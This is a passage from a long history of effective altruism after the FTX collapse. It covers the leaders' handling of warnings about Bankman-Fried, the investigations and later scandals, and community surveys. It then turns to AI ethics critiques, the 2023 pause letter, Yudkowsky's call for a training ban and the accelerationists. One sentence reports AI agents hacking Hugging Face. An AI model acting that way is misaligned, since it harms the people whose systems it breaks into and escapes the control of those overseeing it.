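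The planning document and the emails were written at the time, but the claim that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay during a phone call comes from Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and close friend of Mac Aulay, who was waiting with her in an airport during the call. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. One senior effective altruist told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier politics at CEA, which may help explain why they did not act on what she told them.

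None of the people who raised concerns said they had warned of a crime, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the walkout. A former Alameda employee emphasized this in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a reply on the Forum. People who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand what Alameda later did with FTX customers' money.

That is a good defence against the charge that the leaders knew about the fraud, but it doesn't explain why they kept recommending Bankman-Fried. Several of his former colleagues had told them that he lied and kept poor accounts, which was reason enough not to vouch for him to Elon Musk before the Twitter purchase or help him run a charitable fund.

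### The investigations

Most of the organisations MacAskill had helped to found, including CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, were legally part of two charities called Effective Ventures, one British and one American. The charities hired the law firm Mintz to investigate their relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud.

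That finding is nearly all the public has seen of the investigation. In Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, Zachary Robinson explained in late 2023 that publishing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and weaken the charities' legal privileges. He acknowledged that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern". The published finding leaves open how the leaders responded to the warnings they did receive.

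In the same post, Robinson announced that the two charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. He also said that Effective Ventures would break up and its projects would become independent organisations over the following year or two. In a later post, the head of Effective Ventures acknowledged that some members felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed" by leaders.

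Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from an Effective Ventures board in 2023, wrote that leaders had made "extensive and significant mistakes" before and after the collapse, that some had ignored warning signs, and that the Mintz investigation had mainly concerned the charities' legal exposure. She called for an outside investigation with public results. *We need an independent investigation*, a Forum post from July 2024, quoted her in support of the same demand, but no such report has appeared.

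Britain's Charity Commission held its own inquiry into Effective Ventures' British charity. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* describes a largely favourable result. The trustees had set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 they had received from FTX and told the National Crime Agency that the money might be the proceeds of crime. However, a contributor to the Forum discussion *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry* wrote that effective altruists had long criticised other charities for being ineffective, while one of their own central organisations had lacked basic controls on conflicts of interest.

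### Whether the ideas helped cause the fraud

Some critics and some effective altruists suspected that the movement's philosophy had contributed to the crime. Gideon Lewis-Kraus discussed this suspicion in his *New Yorker* article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*. The argument's premises are that effective altruism encourages people to maximise expected value whatever the risk, lets good ends excuse bad means, and makes the movement defer to anyone who brings enough money.

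The premise about risk starts from the sound observation that a second billion dollars adds little to a billionaire's own life, while the ten-thousandth malaria net protects a child about as well as the first. A billionaire thinking of his own life therefore has good reason not to gamble his first billion, but a donor who cares only about the number of lives saved may be indifferent between a certain billion and a coin toss for two billion. 80,000 Hours had published career advice along these lines since 2012.

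Bankman-Fried took the idea to an extreme. In an interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing. He said he would. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about one in 840.

The usual reply is that Bankman-Fried misapplied the advice. If one small donor among thousands goes bankrupt, the total available for charity hardly changes. But by 2022 he was one of a handful of very large donors, and his causes would lose more if he went bankrupt than they would gain if he doubled his fortune. The advice also concerned people who gamble with their own money, and his customers had not agreed to any gamble.

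Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave the strongest evidence that Bankman-Fried believed the ends justified the means. Testifying against him, she told the jury that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in that philosophy except where they served the greatest good.

MacAskill answered that Bankman-Fried had not lived by the movement's morals, and cited passages in which he and other leading figures had rejected doing harm to achieve good results. In *What We Owe the Future*, he had warned that history was full of people "doing bad things while believing they were doing good". Such passages were common in the movement's literature before the collapse, but many argue that harmful means rarely work in practice, and someone who thinks he is the exception can accept that argument and still steal. Karnofsky had warned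 of the danger two months before FTX fell, in an essay arguing that maximising anything is perilous and that effective altruists avoid the worst results largely because they don't fully put the idea into practice.

The premise about deference concerns the movement's behaviour more than the fraud. If each dollar can save lives, refusing a donor's millions seems to mean that more people die, and a leader who hears rumours about the donor has a reason to disbelieve them. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich, and called this "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist". Universities and museums that don't share the movement's philosophy have also overlooked a great deal in their donors.

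Defenders can also point out that FTX resembled many other frauds. Gerald Cotten, founder of the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, secretly traded with his customers' deposits and lost them, and he had no connection with effective altruism. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed dozens of convicted executives for *Why They Do It* (2016) and concluded that most had never carefully weighed the costs and benefits of their crimes. Only a small part of FTX's missing money could have gone to the movement's causes, since the Future Fund's $160 million is about 2% of what customers lost. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, which undermined the idea that he had acted on principle. He later said she had misunderstood him.

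Ellison's testimony and the interview with Cowen make it plausible that Bankman-Fried's philosophy helped him justify the fraud to himself, but neither shows that he would have behaved differently without it. The movement's practical help to him is better documented. Effective altruists supplied Alameda's first large sums of capital and most of its early staff, and the movement's leaders continued to lend him credibility after former colleagues had complained about him.

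### The other scandals

FTX drew new attention to everything else the movement had done, and several embarrassing stories came out within a year.

In December 2022 many effective altruists learned that Effective Ventures had bought Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue. Open Philanthropy had funded the purchase with a £17 million grant unconnected to FTX. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the Oxford researcher who had led the project, argued on the Forum that good meetings had often changed what people worked on, that renting venues was expensive, and that the charity could resell the house, so the real cost was far below the price. The resale argument was reasonable, but few outsiders expected a movement that asked people to give up luxuries to own a manor. Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024.

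In January 2023 Nick Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was a student. In the email he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked the bluntness of that sentence, and used a racial slur while discussing how others would take it. He had heard that someone was searching the list's archives and wanted to disclose the email first. In the apology he called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying that this was not his field. Many readers thought this refusal was worse than the email because he was now a famous professor. CEA condemned the email, and other effective altruists objected that CEA was denouncing him for something he had written at 23 and already disowned. Oxford opened an investigation and, according to Bostrom,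 concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

In February 2023 TIME reported on sexual harassment and abuse in the movement, based on interviews with more than 30 people. Seven women described experiences ranging from unwanted advances to assault. Most of the accounts came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where effective altruists and rationalists often lived, worked and dated within the same small circle. The man a woman complained about might also be her landlord, a colleague or someone who influenced her funding. CEA replied that it had already acted in several cases, for example by barring people from its events.

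One of the men, whom TIME did not name, had made sexual remarks to a woman who was staying at his home while she applied for a job. Cotton-Barratt identified himself as that man later in the month and resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. Julia Wise, who dealt with such complaints at CEA, had known about the incident before the article appeared and apologised for parts of her handling of it.

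Several defenders pointed out that thirty interviews cannot show whether effective altruism is worse in this respect than universities or technology companies. However, men reported higher satisfaction with the community than other respondents did in the 2022 EA Survey, averaging 7.31 out of 10 compared with 6.93.

In January 2023 a group of effective altruists published "Doing EA Better", a very long critique, on the Forum. They withheld their names because they feared for their careers. They argued that the movement depended on too few donors, deferred too much to a few senior people, trusted its own rough estimates over outside expertise, and welcomed criticism only when it did not challenge existing institutions. They proposed experiments in letting ordinary members help decide where money goes. Cremer and Kemp had recommended something similar a year earlier, and FTX's collapse had made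 the dangers of relying on a few billionaires easier to see.

The post drew hundreds of comments. Many readers agreed with the diagnosis, while others complained that the post made dozens of claims and supported few of them. Some also objected on practical grounds that the movement has no membership list to determine who would get a vote, and that donors are free to take their money elsewhere. Few of the proposed structural changes followed, apart from the break-up of Effective Ventures.

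The last dispute concerned Nonlinear, a small organisation that helped start AI safety projects. Its founders, Emerson Spartz and Kat Woods, travelled and lived with their employees. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, published accounts from two former employees, identified by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe. They said Nonlinear had paid them very little beyond their living costs, isolated them from friends and family, pressed them to break the law in small ways and left them afraid of retaliation. Pace had spent months on the investigation and paid each of them $5,000.

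Before publication, Nonlinear asked Pace for another week to assemble evidence and threatened to sue him for libel if he refused. He refused because he thought a delay would give Nonlinear more time to pressure his sources. In December Nonlinear published a reply with a very large collection of messages and screenshots, denying most of the allegations and accusing Alice of lying. The screenshots made several episodes look different, including the claim that the founders had let Alice go hungry while she was ill. Some readers then criticized Pace for publishing before seeing this evidence. Others thought the undisputed facts, such as employees living with their employers on small stipends, were bad enough. No independent body ever ruled on the dispute.

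### Trust and satisfaction

Rethink Priorities was already running its 2022 survey of effective altruists when FTX collapsed, so it could compare answers from before and after. In December 2022 it added questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found that they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November.

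The crisis had given 58% of respondents concerns about the movement's central organisations and 48% concerns about those organisations' leaders, but only 25% had new concerns about its principles, and 66% said they had none. Nearly a third had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures. The most committed members worried more than others about leaders and organisations, and less about the philosophy. People who favoured longtermist causes, which the Future Fund had financed, had fewer concerns of every kind than those who favoured work on global poverty.

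A year later, a follow-up survey of 398 people found that satisfaction had fallen further, as David Moss, Jamie Elsey and Willem Sleegers reported in *Updates on community health survey results*. The table also draws on Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* and on the 2024 edition of the same survey.

| Survey | Average satisfaction with the community (1–10) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all respondents | 7.16 |
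| 2022, those who answered after the collapse | 6.95 |
| Follow-up, December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

By 2024 average satisfaction was not significantly different from 2020. These figures probably understate the damage, because people who left the movement in disgust were unlikely to fill in its surveys. The low point of 6.77 may be slightly too low, because some respondents to the follow-up came from a Forum post that also advertised a survey on harassment, and they were less satisfied than those who came by email.

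Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy was also lower at the end of 2023 than a year earlier, though most respondents still trusted both. When people explained their dissatisfaction in their own words, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, 3% harassment scandals, 1% Nonlinear and fewer than 1% Wytham Abbey. More people, 22%, cited how the movement chose its causes, often because they thought AI received too much attention.

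The most common change in behaviour was to stop using the name. In the follow-up, 31% of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, 15% had stopped promoting it for a time, and 6% had stopped for good. These respondents were worried about what outsiders would think, although the general public and most students seem to have been largely unaware of the affair, as one reader commented on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA*.

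### Engagement

Attendance at CEA's conferences fell in 2023 and again in 2024, and use of its Forum declined steadily after FTX collapsed. The movement was slow to recognise the decline. In October 2023, CEA estimated in a memo for a meeting of leading effective altruists that programmes for newcomers had grown by 30% that year.

The decline ended in 2025. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*, Angelina Li reported growth of 20–25% at every level of involvement, above the targets of 7.5–10%.

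| Level of involvement | Example | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Clicks a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Regularly involved | Completes an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to act on the ideas | Attends an EA Global conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Making a significant contribution | Has used CEA's programmes and holds a job that CEA considers high-impact | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

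The growth was uneven. Attendance at EA Global, the main conference series, rose by 28%, and the audience for virtual events more than doubled. The number of people who logged in to the Forum rose by 1%, and the number who regularly read and posted there did not grow. Li reports 20% growth for regional conferences, but her attendance figures, 2,866 and 3,238, imply 13%. She extrapolated the end-of-year data in the last row of the table because a data supplier failed.

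Higher spending alone does not explain the increase. CEA's operating costs rose by 7% to $21.8 million, or by only 0.4% excluding two operations it had newly taken over. In CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, Robinson credits the organisation's new strategy. However, CEA was measuring its own success and chose what to count. It published these totals only for 2024 and 2025, so they do not show whether its programmes have returned to their size before FTX collapsed.

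## 2021–2026: criticism from AI ethics scholars and the left

In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". They argued that large language models string words together by probability without understanding them, and that training ever larger ones wastes energy and reproduces the prejudices of the internet. Google had already forced Gebru out in a dispute over the draft, though the company called it a resignation. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Scholars like her, who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions, usually call their field AI ethics. Many came to see effective altruists and AI safety researchers as opponents.

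Critics in AI ethics and on the political left make four main charges: that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, that it advertises AI companies' products, that longtermism descends from eugenics, and that the movement gives billionaires a moral licence. Each charge needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one without the others.

### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors replied within days in a statement from DAIR (2023). They agreed that synthetic media should carry watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but rejected most of the rest. They said the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers,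 taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed this on longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology.

They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering violent material. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

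### Distraction from present harms

Some people who warn about extinction have invited the charge that the AI safety field treats racism as a lesser problem. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes his reply as evidence for the charge.

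The journal *Nature* took the critics' side in a June 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre for existential risk with Tallinn, replied in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he thought the safety standard for a threat to the whole species should be at least as strict. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore needs very strong evidence that it is negligible. Price also thought that regulators had to deal with both kinds of harm. His argument is a good reason not to dismiss the risk of extinction, but time and money are limited, as he acknowledged, and attention to one harm may still reduce attention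 to the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

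The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
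| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not appear in the larger Study 3. In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

However, participants answered right after reading a few items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, whereas the public has had years of such coverage. They came from a paid survey site and were not a random sample. The rating scale also let them express concern about every risk at once, whereas legislatures and foundations must divide limited time and money among risks. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically"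 at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support that conclusion for public concern but not for funding or legislation.

Silva and Oduro looked for evidence of distraction in research by having a language model sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

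Part of this contrast comes from the sorting rules. The model had to put each paper in a single category, and its instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper about racist AI would normally count as ethics whatever its authors called it. The growth of safety research also does not show that ethics research lost ground. The ethics conferences in the sample accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, slightly faster growth than in the sample as a whole.

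Company policy offers better support for the charge. Frontier AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards. Silva and Oduro point out that these cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most have no trigger for racial discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian company Cohere are exceptions. The safety movement's idea of danger has clearly shaped these frameworks, but the companies might not have made commitments on discrimination even without the movement's influence.

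### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. *Nature* argued in an editorial that such warnings encourage investment and weaken the case for regulation. An essay in the science magazine Undark questioned why people who profit from AI were leading the warnings, and suggested that a hypothetical threat burdens them less than present harms would. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that predictions of both catastrophe and utopia let companies present their work as a moral duty.

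This account of motives fits some company executives better than the movement. Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman machines long before anyone had one to sell, and the pause letter asked companies to stop training their best models. The warnings may still have helped the companies, but that is hard to establish because investors had many other reasons to expect profits from AI. *Nature*'s claim about regulation looks doubtful. By late 2023, as Price noted, the White House and the British government were discussing existential risk, and Britain had held a summit on AI safety.

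The critics also assumed that the dangers were imaginary. That was easier to believe in 2023 than after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she criticised the letter. The hack was far less serious than extinction, but it was a present harm of the kind safety researchers had warned about.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the eugenics charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle", which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. They wanted to explain why so many organisations were trying to build AGI. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, press investigations into who funded whom, and histories of eugenics.

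The acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians hope people will settle space and become or create many new kinds of mind, and modern cosmists want much the same. Singularitarians expect humans to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

Gebru and Torres trace the lineage to Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist whose followers tried to improve the human "stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. They call this first-wave eugenics. A second wave followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation. Transhumanism links the two waves because eugenicists developed it, including the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term in 1957 and later led the British Eugenics Society.

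Gebru and Torres also argue that the seven ideologies have more in common than their origins. They say that many people belong to several of the communities, and that members expect technology to bring either paradise or apocalypse, value IQ highly and often hold the same prejudices as the old eugenicists. They add that billionaires fund much of the communities' activity.

Gebru and Torres infer from this that the old wish for superior people has become a wish for a superior machine, and that this wish drives the race to build AGI even though many of the engineers involved do not share the ideologies. They add that a machine meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design a proper safety test for it. They also argue that companies can call themselves "AI safety" organisations and avoid answering for the harm they do. They want researchers to build systems for specific purposes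 instead.

The point about testing is serious and does not depend on the history of eugenics. One objection to the historical argument is that an idea's origins do not make it false or harmful. Galton also helped to found modern statistics, and researchers still use correlation coefficients despite his role in eugenics. Gebru and Torres can answer that the prejudices survive, as in Bostrom's 1996 email. But remarks by prominent people cannot show how common such attitudes are among the thousands of others in the movement.

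The paper's explanation of the race to build AGI is partly right. People from these communities did help start the current race, for example through Tallinn's investment in DeepMind and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. But eugenics adds little to the explanation. Computer scientists were already trying to match human intelligence in the 1950s, decades before the transhumanist movement began in the late 1980s, according to a digest of the paper by Globaia, an educational group.

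*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Brennan, appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan objected mainly that the label groups opponents together. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan grants that they share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that the human mind is not unique and that AI will determine the future. But these assumptions don't predict which policies they support, just as a shared belief in elections doesn't predict the policies of Republicans and Democrats.

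Torres has replied to this kind of objection by comparing the two groups' goals. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page introducing the paper, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of some leading thinkers, but it does little to settle a dispute over whether to build the technology now. According to Brennan, Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Andreessen is.

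Brennan also accused Torres of treating philosophers' thought experiments as plans. Effective altruists debate whether it could be acceptable to work for an evil organisation to donate the salary, but 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Bankman-Fried is an awkward exception, because he was willing to keep staking the world on bets.

### AI safety as an epistemic community

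In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues explained the movement's influence through its present institutions instead of its ancestors. To learn how the field sustains itself, they examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" argued that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The community's activities reinforce one another. A computer science student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, get career advice from other members and take a job at an AI company. Members' forum posts would then influence how the student tried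 to make models safer. Because members also work in universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach people who have never heard of the community. The community expanded with help from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and survived his downfall.

The study by Ahmed and her colleagues shows why agreement within AI safety is weaker evidence than it looks, since many of those who agree read the same books and took the same advice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar worry, that by developing outside universities the field may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. How a community spreads its beliefs does not settle whether they are true, however. Ahmed and her colleagues also did not set out to examine AI ethics or other rival communities in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed.

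### A moral licence for wealth

The charge about billionaires returned in autumn 2026, when the movement's clash with the Trump administration put it back in the news. The New Republic argued that effective altruism, and longtermism especially, comes close to a "moral permission structure" that celebrates wealth and excuses opulence as a step towards a better future. It acknowledged that this was not true of everyone in the movement and that some members fund worthy projects. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a related explanation from ethics scholars of why rich people worry about extinction: it is the one AI harm that elites cannot expect to escape.

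The New Republic relies heavily on Bankman-Fried's admission that his talk of ethics had been a front. If that was true, he used the philosophy to look good to other people rather than to ease his own conscience. Most of the other billionaires it names, including Musk, Thiel, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were rich before the term "effective altruism" existed. The philosophy also makes demands on the rich, and Moskovitz and Tuna have given away billions of dollars. But a donor on that scale still has power and can strongly influence which dangers researchers study, as Cremer and Kemp had complained.

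Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning political site, addressed the subject in September 2026, after a thread by the AI researcher Jacob Coxon caused widespread alarm. It noted that Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists. It called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and said it was wary because so many of the people predicting doom believed them. But it also described some of the AI companies' research as reckless, and warned readers that the absurdity of these ideas did not mean AI was fine. Unlike DAIR, which had treated the danger as a fantasy in 2023, Talking Points Memo left open the question of whether it was real.

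### Cooperation on legislation

Groups from the two traditions have cooperated most in California. Encode, a youth organisation, began in 2020 by campaigning against a ballot measure that would have introduced risk-scoring algorithms in bail decisions. In 2024 it sponsored SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, together with an economic-justice group and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Encode and the economic-justice group then sponsored a narrower bill, SB 53, with another safety organisation, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

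Civil rights, child protection and AI safety groups also opposed a federal proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which provides some of the openness DAIR had demanded. It does not require them to disclose their training data, and its safety rules cover catastrophes but not discrimination.

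## 2023–2024: accelerationists, Washington press coverage and the OpenAI board

The pause letter that Gebru and her co-authors attacked was one of three short texts that brought AI risk to the general public in spring 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and the more capable GPT-4 in mid-March. By the end of May, newspapers, senators and the White House press corps were discussing whether AI could wipe out humanity.

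### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if companies did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules that would have to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for the harm AI causes.

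More than 1,800 people had signed by the end of that week, according to Reuters, and the institute later counted 31,810. Its newsletter most prominently featured Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Few people at the leading AI companies signed. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, citing Vice, noted that several early signatures were fake, including those of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute then began verifying new names.

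Elon Musk's signature drew the most suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018, and his foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Max Tegmark told Reuters that the idea that Musk was using the letter to slow a competitor was "hilarious", and said Musk had no part in drafting it. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Some researchers whose work the letter cited also objected. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut said AI could worsen the risks of nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". Without a measurable threshold, outsiders could not verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) answered a different complaint, explaining that the pause would not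 cover all AI research or products already on the market, but no leading company paused.

### Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March he argued in *TIME* that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big clusters of specialised chips used to train AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

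The article became notorious for its passage on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The American Presidency Project's transcript records laughter in the room. The reporter continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said the administration took the issue very seriously and had a "comprehensive process" under way. Vice objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his own plan might cause.

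Yudkowsky defended the passage in a 2026 post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that a ban has to work everywhere because a superhuman AI built in one country could kill people in all of them. He also argued that a treaty nobody will enforce is not a real treaty, and that states should say in advance when they would use force, since wars often start when one side misjudges the other. He said he had meant lawful force by states using conventional weapons, and he accused some accelerationists of inventing a quotation in which he called for "nuking" datacentres.

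He is right about the quotation, but he had told governments to accept a nuclear risk, so his critics did not invent it. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely catastrophe is without a ban. A dangerous remedy can be acceptable to someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, while someone who puts it at 10% or 20% may reasonably find the remedy worse. Effective altruists divided along these lines. Some of his defenders noted that Israel had bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war. But neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are little guide to what would follow a strike on China.

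### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence, 22-word statement saying that the world should take the danger of AI wiping out humanity as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no particular policy. More than 350 people signed at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

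Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the details, and a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk was received more respectfully than Yudkowsky had been, but many people distrusted the executives who signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that social media companies had asked for regulation and then helped write it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that the center's funding was opaque, and the center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about it. Open Philanthropy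 had disclosed a grant to the center of about $5 million.

Suspicion of the executives does not explain why the academics signed, or why Hinton left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement was good evidence that concern about extinction had spread well beyond effective altruists and rationalists. It was weaker evidence of what the companies would do, because a chief executive could sign it and keep building more powerful models without breaking any promise.

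### The accelerationists

Accelerationists think people should develop AI as fast as possible. Their best-known label, "e/acc", is short for "effective accelerationism" and plays on the name of effective altruism. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), they expect faster medical progress, higher living standards and machines that take over dangerous work. The piece distinguishes them from the "tech right", who share their optimism but put more weight on American dominance.

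Two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out the e/acc creed in online posts in 2022. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The two writers started from a physics theory that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. They argued that life, markets and AI are stages in one process, and that people should help it along instead of trying to control it. They claimed no special loyalty to biological life.

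Even if the physics is right, that does not mean people should promote whatever the universe tends towards. Accelerationists who are indifferent to biology also concede much of what AI safety researchers fear, that the process might continue without humans.

The posts make a better case against central control, arguing that anyone able to stop AI everywhere would hold frightening power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shared that fear in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". But he argued that some technologies favour attackers and others favour defenders, so people should speed up work on the defensive ones, such as vaccines and secure software, so that they arrive before the dangerous ones.

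The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought accelerationism a much larger audience with two essays in 2023. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June, he answered the main fears about AI one by one.

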